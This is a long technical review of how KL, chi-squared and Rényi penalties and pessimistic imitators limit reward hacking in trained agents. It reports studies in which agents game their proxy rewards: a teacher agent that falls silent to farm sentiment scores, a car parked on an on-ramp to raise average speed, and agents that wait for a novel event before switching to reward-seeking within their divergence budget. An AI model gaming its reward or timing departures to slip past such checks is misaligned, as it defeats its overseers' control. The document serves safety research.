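The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but a training run may never reach them. A commenter on the forum post objected that the extreme outcomes would have to occur during training, where their huge rewards would make them easy to catch as outliers. The objection is partly right. A run that samples a million texts has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering an error that the default policy makes once in 10^12 attempts. However, the same run would encounter about a hundred errors above 100, and if larger errors lie close to smaller ones, training can climb from one to the next. The reply to the commenter was that future agents might work out the reward function and seek the extremes without having seen them, or might learn by processes too opaque for people to spot the outliers.

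The errors are harder to detect after training. The policy in the table's last row makes an enormous error once in 100,000 outputs, so a test of 1,000 outputs would miss these errors 99% of the time.

Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence would more likely both grow under an ordinary penalty, so utility could rise too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. They imagine an agent that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it cheats and how severely. In the t^(−2) example, an agent that cheats one time in a thousand can make its cheating ten times as severe with an extra 0.005 nats of divergence. The agent would soon seem to raise its reward more by using the allowed divergence for severe cheating than for quality.

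### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, a much more realistic default policy.

They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and computed the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the largest values exceed a cut-off. For a power-law tail t^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a as the cut-off varies, so it would settle near 0.5 in the example above. For Llama's texts it never settled, and the scores looked approximately normal. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked normal too. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, because the estimate hovered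 around 0.20 at the upper end, which would fit a tail of t^(−5), but fluctuated too much to be conclusive.

Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method originally used to find prompts that defeat a model's safety training. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward for a divergence of 13.35 nats, a far worse trade-off than the one in the table.

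The evidence therefore suggests light tails in these two models, but it is incomplete. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible texts. A light-tailed reward also doesn't strictly prove a light-tailed error, since heavy tails in error and utility could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Finally, 30,000 samples provide little information about events rarer than one in 30,000, and the dangerous policies get their reward from such events.

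*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting a judge on samples from the default policy can leave errors for optimisation to exploit. In the paper's simplified model, a judge overrates K kinds of bad output that the default produces with total probability ε, and experts correct the judge on whatever outputs they label. With K = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, the theorem implies that about 1.9 million labels on the default's outputs would still leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. About 20,000 labels are enough if the outputs come from a model already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with samples of this second kind reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with the default's samples did not. The judge's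 errors in the simplified model are bounded, so ordinary reward hacking can occur even with light tails, although light tails do rule out unlimited reward at vanishing divergence.

Later work has added few direct measurements. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail for each prompt and select answers more cautiously when it is heavy. However, their rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, which is nearly the opposite of a rare, enormous error.

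We also can't infer much about other rewards from learned preference scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists several rewards where heavy tails are more likely. Financial returns and personal wealth are heavy-tailed. Agents that exploit bugs in physics simulators sometimes obtain values thousands of times higher than normal, and a person or model that rates work on an open-ended scale might be manipulated into giving an extremely high number. An agent rewarded for earning money or simulator points could therefore face the problem even if every current preference model is safe from it.

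### Bounding the reward

Capping the reward for each outcome removes the unlimited gain. If scores range from 0 to 10, moving probability 0.001 onto any set of outcomes raises the average by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues point out that compressing only the average reward into a fixed range makes things worse, because a few extreme errors can then bring the score close to its maximum with almost no divergence, and any further departure from the default just adds to the penalty.

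Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards on the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B. Their preferred method subtracts a reference answer's score from the reward and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1. After one pass through the data, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 70.8% of the time, adjusted for length, compared with 0.1% with the raw reward. Rescaling the reward by the lowest and highest scores so far gave 67.0%, but clipping it to within one standard deviation of the running average gave 0%. Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the average, so they rise as the model learns to inflate its scores. The experiment concerned ordinary reward hacking and provides little evidence about heavy tails.

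Bounding the reward also discards information when the large values are real. Kwa and colleagues observe that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to take account of enormous gains or losses.

### Penalising large ratios harder

Errors above a million are a billion times more likely under the 0.02-nat policy than under the default. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times more likely. Even if it ranked outcomes by error alone, its average error would be 6.3, compared with the default's 2. But this cap doesn't guarantee that a quantilizer is useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility returns to its starting level as the minimum score for keeping an outcome rises. A quantilizer with a very small q sets a very high minimum score, so its average utility would be close to the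 default's.

Chi-squared divergence penalises the same policy severely. It is the default's average of (π/π0)², minus 1, and here it comes to 0.001²/10^(−12), or one million. It also limits the effect of reward errors in general. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new policy is at most

√(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error under the default).

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses this fact to show that a chi-squared penalty can offset the error that comes from moving away from the default.

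The bound fails if the root-mean-square error is infinite, and at a tail of exactly t^(−2) it is. The failure is slow. With a chi-squared budget of 1, an agent using errors up to a million can raise its average reward by about 5, and using errors up to a trillion raises it by about 7. Heavier tails need a stronger penalty, and Zhang and colleagues study a family of them, the Rényi divergences:

D_α = ln(average of (π/π0)^α under the default) / (α − 1).

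Rényi divergence of order α becomes KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio between the two policies, the ratio that a quantilizer caps. For the t^(−2) tail, bounding the divergence at any α above 2 also bounds the average error. At α = 4 and a divergence of 1, Hölder's inequality keeps the average error below 4.9. Zhang and colleagues' own reward guarantee covers tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but no power laws.

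The researchers tested the idea by making a reward artificially heavy-tailed. They scored a 1.5-billion-parameter language model's answers with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, then raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping its sign. They used a separate, stronger reward model to assess true quality. Under the KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the divergence grew, whereas under Rényi penalties with α from 2 to 10 it typically rose and levelled off. The Rényi penalties also did better when the policy searched for token sequences that fool the reward model. But β was 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the benefit may come from the size of the penalty rather than its form.

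Like the quantilizer's cap, these harsher penalties also make it harder to increase the rate of rare successes. If the default policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, solving it half the time requires a KL divergence of 2.8 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 249.

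## When the default policy is a learned imitation of people

The penalties and caps so far take the default policy as given. When designers want an agent to behave roughly as careful people would, they don't have those people's policy written down, so they train an imitator on records of what the people did. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, distinguish the trusted policy, which is how the people behave, from the imitator that replaces it in the penalty. They argue that an advanced agent can stay close to the imitator and still do things the people never would. This matters for language models, whose usual default is an imitator of human text.

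### Close to the imitator, far from the people

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. If two towns are each 5 km from a third, they are at most 10 km apart, but small KL divergences don't combine this way. Suppose a trusted person, asked to call a coin toss, always calls tails, and an imitator calls heads 1% of the time. KL(person‖imitator) is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes calls heads and the person never does.

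Standard training makes the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising KL(people‖imitator). Under this objective, an imitator that gives 1% of its probability to actions people never take adds only about 0.01 nats to its loss, whereas one that gives zero probability to an action people occasionally take has an infinite loss. A good imitator therefore gives a little probability to almost every action, including those people never take. It rarely takes those actions when it acts by itself, but an agent seeking reward can favour them.

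### What it costs to switch to a simple behaviour

Cohen and colleagues study an imitator that uses Bayes' rule to predict a person's actions. It weights each of many candidate models by how well that model has predicted the person so far, then predicts with the weighted average. In an invented example, one candidate is an ordinary worker who presses a certain button one time in a thousand. Another behaves identically until the start of 2031 and then presses the button at every step. Describing that change takes 30 extra bits, so the imitator initially gives the second candidate 2^(−30) times the weight of the first, or about one billionth.

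Those odds cannot change before 2031, because the two candidates make the same predictions until then. If an agent starts pressing the button in 2031 and never stops, the imitator treats the agent's actions as the person's, so each press is evidence for the second candidate.

| Presses in a row | KL from the imitator (nats) | KL from the ordinary worker (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
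| 3 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 20.8 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 20.8 | 6,908 |

After four presses, the imitator assigns a probability close to 1 to the hypothesis that the actions it observes come from a button-presser, so each further press adds almost nothing to the KL penalty. If the people are in fact ordinary workers, the divergence from their actual policy still grows by 6.9 nats with each press.

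The imitator averages the predictions of different rules, so if it gives weight w to the rule that the agent adopts, its probability for any sequence of future actions is at least w times the agent's. The log ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's therefore cannot exceed ln(1/w), however long the sequence. With w = 2^(−30), this limit is 30 · ln 2, or about 20.8 nats.

The main theorem replaces the button with reward. Cohen and colleagues take the imitator to be Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n). Let U be the agent's reward function and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For every program in the mixture, they construct a twin that behaves like the original until E and then plans for near-maximal U. The twin needs a test for E, a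 definition of U, a number u that fixes how near to the maximum it must get, and some fixed code for the planning and the switch. Its extra length is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program for each item and d is the length of the fixed code.

A very long plan can still count as simple here, because the twin contains a method for finding the plan rather than the plan itself. Solomonoff induction also ignores how long a program takes to run.

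Each twin made the same predictions as its original before E, so it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of its original's weight, whichever originals the evidence favours. Together, the twins hold more than 2^(−Δ) of the total. The agent can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking and continue for the rest of its task with a KL divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats. The preprint states the bound as Δ/log 2. In base 2 that is Δ, the bound in bits. With natural logarithms it is about twice the bound the proof supports, so it is still true but looser. Cohen and colleagues measure the divergence for the worst possible sequence of observations, which makes their KL limit stricter than a limit on the average divergence.

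The theorem does not give a value for d, and the size of d matters. A budget of 20 nats equals 29 bits, or less than four characters of ordinary program text, which is too little to write a planner. If the whole change took 500 bits, it would require 347 nats, which an allowance of 0.05 nats per token would reach in about 7,000 tokens.

A cap on probability ratios would handle the same weakness much better. In the button example, the imitator assigns a stray probability of one in a billion to pressing the button permanently. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied once to a whole plan, could raise that probability to at most one in a hundred million.

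### Why more demonstrations barely help

More data makes the imitator better at predicting people in familiar situations, which restricts the agent in those situations. But it doesn't help distinguish the twins from their originals, because they differ only after an event that the data do not contain.

An agent whose task is not urgent can exploit this by waiting. It uses none of its KL budget while it copies the imitator, so it can start optimising with the full budget when something new happens.

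There is also always a simple new event still to come. Reaching step ten million for the first time is simple because a round number takes far fewer bits to describe than most numbers of its size. After a million steps the next power of ten is 10^7, and after a trillion it is 10^13, but writing the exponent 13 instead of 7 takes fewer than two extra bits in a standard encoding. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. An agent need not wait for step 10^13, since a new law or an unfamiliar piece of equipment might serve just as well if it has a short description.

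One part of Δ does grow with experience. As the theorem stands, u includes the probability of everything the agent has observed so far, which shrinks as the history gets longer. The number of bits needed to describe the size of that probability grows roughly with the logarithm of the history's length. Making the history a million times longer adds about 22 bits, or 15 nats, to the bound, which is a small improvement for so much more data.

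### The silent teacher

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, played the student. After each of the student's replies, a small sentiment classifier scored the reply's tone from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The teacher's default policy was also Mixtral, in its base version, which has learned only to predict text.

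The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty made no difference, and a penalty large enough to prevent such strategies kept the agent from learning at all. They then built a hard limit into the agent. For each token, the network outputs the fraction of its remaining KL budget to use, and the program mixes the network's probabilities with the default's so that the divergence matches that amount. After each token, the program subtracts the log ratio from the budget. Training ran for six million steps, and the budget rose gradually from zero over the first three million. The researchers did three runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

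With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message was empty, the student's reply was too, and the classifier scored it as neutral, at 0.5. This increases the total reward because the agent is rewarded for every reply, and silent exchanges use very few tokens. If a pleasant exchange took 50 tokens and scored 0.9, five would fit into an episode and earn 4.5. The same episode could fit 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens each, which would earn 16. The agent also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which made room for more replies.

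The agent used a large part of its KL budget on the first few empty messages. After those, Mixtral assigned high probability to further empty messages, so the penalty for continuing was nearly zero. The 10-nat agent used almost all of its budget the same way, with moderate success. It could not guarantee that the student's replies were empty, and its budget was too small for the change of spacing.

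GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it preferred each side, with margins of error of about 2 to 5 points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. default | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. default | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

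The bad reward predictably produced bad teaching, but it is more informative that the agent needed so little divergence to get there. Mixtral's predictions after the first few silences were not obviously wrong, since a person who has ignored five messages may well ignore a sixth, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it made the first few silences too probable. If an agent always follows a behaviour and its KL divergence from the default is 10 nats, the default produces that behaviour about once in 22,000 attempts. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you", and infer that the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This inference rests on a judgement about how teachers behave, not a measurement, and the figure of 22,000 is exact only for an agent that stays silent in every episode.

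The experiment leaves several premises untested. Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. Silence was probably the best policy for this reward, but it would be simple even if it were not optimal. The agent was also far too weak to be the general planner in the proof. The experiment varied the budget and the length of the conversation, but not the amount of training data or the novelty of the situation, on which the theorem chiefly depends. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian reasoner, though it was trained on the objective that a Bayesian would choose. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite evidence that large neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. This makes the idealisation more relevant to real systems, but it does not show that any of them has learned to anticipate a superhuman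 planner.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers often quote KL divergence per token, and a small figure sounds reassuring. For the 20-nat agent, the average was at most about 0.08 nats per token over 256 tokens. Doubling the length of the conversation with the same total budget would halve this figure, so one might expect the agent to behave more normally.

When Cohen and colleagues retrained their agents on conversations of 512 tokens, empty messages were about as frequent as before with a KL budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20 nats. The switch to silence uses up budget only once, so a longer conversation gives the agent more time to stay silent. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and one of 20 nats over 512 allow the same average divergence per token, but only the larger budget was enough for a reliable switch.

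A penalty weight has the same weakness. Suppose the new behaviour earns an extra reward of g per step and the switch adds 20.8 nats of divergence. Over T steps the agent gains g·T in reward and incurs a penalty of 20.8β, so switching is worthwhile whenever T exceeds 20.8β/g. At β = 1 and g = 0.1, that threshold is 208 steps, and doubling β only doubles it. If the penalty used the real worker from the button example as the default, each press would add 6.9 nats for as long as the agent continued, and at β = 1 pressing would not be worthwhile for a task of any length.

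This complicates the earlier point that a diligent agent making many small departures can incur a larger penalty than one making a single extreme departure. An imitator that updates on the agent's actions can come to expect the small departures too, provided they follow a pattern it can recognise. Designers who want to know how far an agent could have moved should therefore look at the total penalty over an episode, though even a small total guarantees closeness only to the imitator.

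### Limits on total variation

Part of the trouble is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so total variation distance, which does, might seem a natural replacement. It is half the sum of |π(a) − π0(a)| over all actions, or equivalently the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. If the agent is within 0.05 of the imitator by this measure, and the imitator is within 0.01 of the people, the agent is within 0.06 of the people.

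Cohen and colleagues prove that such a limit still has a bad effect. The best policy under the limit makes an action more likely than the default does only if that action maximises the proxy reward. Suppose instead that it raised the probability of an action a above its default level, although another action b earned more. Moving a small probability ε from a to b would then increase the reward. It would subtract ε/2 from the distance at a and add at most ε/2 at b, so the total distance would not grow, and the original policy could not have been the best. For a task with many steps, the same exchange works between whole sequences of actions and observations.

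In the three-plan example, under a total-variation limit of 5%, the agent moves five percentage points of probability from leaving the task undone to exploiting the scoring flaw. The chance of proper work stays at 10%, exploitation rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, and the average true reward falls by half.

The result holds even if the default is the trusted policy itself. If the people never exploited the flaw, an agent under the total-variation limit would still exploit it 5% of the time. Any finite limit on KL divergence from those people would rule out the exploit, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL is safer. A total-variation limit caps the added probability of any catastrophe, but a cap of one in a million would leave the agent almost no freedom to improve on the default.

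### An imitator that assumes the worst

Cohen and colleagues' proposed fix keeps the KL penalty but uses a different imitator, taken from earlier work by Cohen and Hutter on learning from demonstrations. This imitator ranks its candidate models by weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. Suppose four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. With α = 0.05, the imitator keeps the first three, since 0.08 is more than 5% of 0.98, and drops the last, since 0.02 is less than 5% of 1. A smaller α keeps more models.

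The imitator then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it. Suppose those three models give "open the valve" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and "leave it shut" probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The imitator opens the valve with probability 0.5, leaves it shut with probability 0.3, and asks a person what to do with the remaining probability of 0.2. It asks more often when the remaining models disagree, as they are likely to in an unfamiliar situation.

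Taking the minimum reverses the effect of the twins. An extra model can then only lower the imitator's probabilities, whereas in an ordinary average a model that predicts strange behaviour raises the probability of that behaviour. As long as the ordinary worker is among the models kept, a thousand presses of the button incur a penalty of at least 6,908 nats, whatever the button-presser's weight.

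The guarantee requires the true model of the person to be among the candidates. If its starting weight is w, and α is less than δ · w, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never drops it. In that case the imitator's probability for every action is no higher than the person's, and therefore

KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖person).

Any KL limit the agent satisfies relative to this imitator also holds relative to the person. If the person would never do something, the agent can't do it under any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

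The repair restores the guarantee that a KL limit would give if the default were a trusted policy. That guarantee is still weak for accidents that careful people cause only rarely.

The main practical drawback is that the imitator needs help. Cohen and Hutter's earlier work shows that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability tends to zero. It could fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would still mean about 2,000 requests in the first million decisions. The imitator may also need a tiny α. If the true model has a starting weight of 2^(−30) and the designers accept a 1% chance of losing it, α must be below about 10^(−11). The imitator then keeps almost every model until the evidence has nearly ruled it out, and any one of these models can block a sensible action. A realistic description of a person would be far longer than 30 bits and would need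 a far smaller α. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post that presents the imitator, its designers write that they think the bounds could be much tighter.

Nobody can yet run this imitator either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but the guarantee no longer holds if the group leaves out the true model. They are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

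The penalised agent must also be allowed to refuse to act, because the imitator might assign zero probability to every available action, and any choice would then have infinite divergence. Giving unfinished episodes a reward of zero encourages the agent to act when it can.

### Objections and a later proposal

In a forum discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another doubted that staying close to human behaviour is a fundamentally tighter restriction than relying on reward, since neither always extends to new situations. The reply was that reward probably extends further. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if none of them would have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect their method to allow safe, somewhat better-than-human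 performance, but they offer no route to the best possible performance.

One reader also suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens, so that behaviour must look normal in outline too, but thought the idea needed testing. Summarising can't increase a KL divergence, so a limit on summaries would add something only if it were tighter than the limit on tokens.

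Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 proposal replaces the penalty on departures from human behaviour with an aversion to novelty. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats rewards as low as −L as possible. Once it has learned to expect rewards near 1, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, a trusted person or program. The mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognise every dangerous one.

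The argument about twins now makes the agent cautious. For any model of the world, the mixture also contains a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts a reward of −L forever. If the agent assigns probability p to such an outcome, its predicted value is at most (1 − p) − p·L, which falls to −1 when p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a 2% chance of disaster is enough to make the agent hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimising part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has done so.

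They also prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. To achieve this, the agent must follow mentors at random intervals, less and less often. Under the schedule in their theorem, the frequency falls slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would be in control at least 70% of the time around the millionth step and still about 4% around the trillionth.

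A larger L protects against more complicated events but weakens the performance guarantee. By the same counting as before, covering events of up to 30 bits, including the fixed code, requires an L of about two billion. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall against its mentors contains the term 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3), but that total can never exceed T over T steps. With L at two billion, the bound is therefore uninformative until the agent has taken more than 10^58 steps.

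## Chi-squared penalties on the states an agent visits

A pessimistic imitator, used as the default policy, would keep an agent's behaviour close to that of careful people whatever reward it received. An ordinary default can't guarantee this, but the guarantee may be unnecessary if the proxy reward is partly right. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out how much protection a partly right proxy allows. They change the usual penalty by comparing the states that two policies reach as well as their actions, and by replacing KL with chi-squared divergence.

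### A proxy that works under the default

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they expect. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars share a highway and its on-ramp with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and reward average speed, because in normal traffic faster travel means shorter commutes. An agent trained on speed alone learns to park a car on the on-ramp indefinitely. Highway traffic flows freely, but the drivers stuck behind the parked car never arrive.

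To make this precise, Laidlaw and colleagues use the occupancy measure, the share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t).

The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight. The shares add up to one, and the average reward weighted by them equals the policy's return multiplied by 1 − γ.

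A proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over states and actions drawn from the default policy's occupancy measure. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in states the default never visits. A learned reward model has a correlation of at least 0.8 if its mean squared error under the default is at most 20% of the true reward's variance. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an r-correlated proxy produces a policy with a lower true return than the default.

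The threshold is lenient when the default is poor. An agent that regularly exploits a scoring flaw but still beats the default does not count as reward hacking under this definition.

### From correlation to a guarantee

Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the default, and call them Z (true) and Z̃ (proxy). The part of the proxy that can mislead the agent is e = Z̃ − rZ. Under the default it has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching from the default to another policy can change the mean of e by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. Therefore

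proxy gain − r · (true gain) ≤ √((1 − r²) · χ²),

and rearranging gives the guarantee:

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)] / r.

Both gains are in standard deviations. With a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if r = 0.8 and at least 0.15 if r = 0.3. The agent should therefore maximise

J(π) = (proxy return) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ · √(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the default. The guarantee requires the agent to avoid everything the default never does, and it needs finite variances, which the heaviest-tailed errors lack.

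Those two figures are the highest the formula can give at χ² = 1, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain is more than √(1 − r²) times that maximum, which means more than 60% of it at r = 0.8 and 95% at r = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every r between 0 and 1 there are environments where some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy has a guarantee above zero.

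Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the same two cases, the second bound gives 0.8 and 0.3. Some algebra shows that it is never weaker than the first bound and that the two are positive for exactly the same policies. The second bound can therefore guarantee a larger improvement, but only for policies that the first bound already shows to be improvements.

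### The three plans under a chi-squared penalty

In the three-plan example, the agent can leave the task undone, do it properly or exploit a scoring flaw. The proxy reward looks reasonable because its correlation with the true reward is 0.604 under the default policy. With the chi-squared penalty at the weight given by the theory, λ = 0.345, the best policy does the task properly 85.6% of the time and exploits the flaw 14.4% of the time. Its average true reward is 0.71, compared with 0.10 for the default. With a KL penalty, no weight produced a policy that did the task properly more than 13.7% of the time.

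However, the designers have to know the correlation to set λ, and they can't measure it without access to the true reward. The next table gives the best policy when they assume different values for the correlation.

| Assumed correlation | Done properly | Exploited | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0.80 |
| 0.604 (actual) | 85.6% | 14.4% | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 0.55 |
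| 0.75 | 40% | 60% | −0.21 |
| 0.76 | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |

Underestimating the correlation is harmless here, but a modest overestimate is disastrous, and overestimates are easy to make. If the designers carefully score 1,000 of the default policy's attempts, there is a 37% chance that none contains the exploit. The two rewards then agree on every attempt, so the measured correlation is 1 and the prescribed penalty is zero.

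### States instead of actions

Small changes in an agent's actions can add up to a large change in the states it visits. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, an agent that gives slightly less insulin than the default policy at each step has action probabilities close to the default's, but the patient's blood glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove this using an environment with one irreversible step. In a simplified version, a machine starts in good condition, and a shortcut puts it permanently in bad condition. The default policy takes the shortcut with 1% probability at each step, and a new policy takes it with 2%. With γ = 0.99, the share of time in bad condition rises from 50% to 66%, yet the KL divergence between the action probabilities averages only 0.0013 nats per step. If the proxy wrongly gives the bad condition a higher reward, the gain easily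 outweighs such a penalty. The theorem covers a broad family of penalties on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, averaged over time. For any r below 1, there is an environment where a policy scores higher than the default on the penalised objective but has a lower true return.

This result depends a good deal on the averaging. In the machine example, the discounted total of the KL penalty is 0.13 nats, a hundred times the average, and such a total is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures (about 0.06 here). A penalty on the total would therefore reflect the drift, but it would also penalise differences in action that don't affect which states the agent visits, such as the maintenance robot's taps on its valve. When rewards depend only on the state, the guarantee also holds for an occupancy measure that leaves actions out, and a penalty based on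 that measure doesn't penalise the taps.

For language models the distinction mostly disappears. Only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the occupancy measures differ exactly as much as the probabilities of the texts do. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ more as models hold longer conversations and use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, including the tools' replies, the environment's probabilities still cancel and the KL penalties remain equivalent. They differ only if the penalty is computed on something that many transcripts can lead to, such as the files on a computer.

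### What chi-squared adds

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ_0 over the states the agent visits, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. If the agent visits a state a thousand times as often as the default policy does, each visit counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

The effect on rare catastrophes is large. If the default causes one with probability p, a chi-squared limit of C allows the agent a probability of at most

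p + √(C · p · (1 − p)).

The quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1 nat has a chi-squared divergence of 1.72. For a catastrophe with a one-in-a-million chance under the default policy, a chi-squared limit of 1.72 allows a risk of about 0.13%, compared with 9.5% under the 1-nat KL limit and 2.7 in a million under the quantilizer's own cap. A safer default also reduces the permitted risk by a larger factor under chi-squared than under KL. If the default's risk falls to one in a billion, the risk permitted under chi-squared falls to 0.004%, because it shrinks with the square root of the default's risk.

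### Estimating the divergence with a second network

A program can read action probabilities straight from a policy, but it can't read off how often the policy visits a state. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate this with a discriminator, a second neural network that learns to tell the agent's experience from the default's. It receives a state and an action and outputs a number d. Training minimises the average of ln(1 + e^(−d)) over the agent's samples plus the average of ln(1 + e^d) over the default's. The best possible output is

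d = ln(μ_π / μ_0).

For example, if the agent visits a state four times as often as the default policy does, a sample from that state is four times as likely to come from the agent as from the default, and the ideal output d is ln 4. The average of e^d − 1 over the agent's samples estimates χ².

Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats three steps. It collects experience from both policies, updates the discriminator, and trains the agent by PPO on the adjusted reward

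proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · (e^d − 1).

Since e^d can become extremely large, ORPO limits how far this adjustment can change the reward at any step. Without the limit, training crashed with numerical errors. Making the limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But any such limit gives up part of the reason for choosing chi-squared, because the adjustment stops growing once it reaches the limit, however rarely the default visits a state. In the pandemic experiment, the limit was 0.1, about 1.25 standard deviations of the default's proxy reward.

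### Traffic, lockdowns, insulin and text

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four realistic settings.

- **Traffic.** The default imitates a standard model of human driving. The true reward is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed.
- **Pandemic.** The agent sets lockdown levels. The default imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
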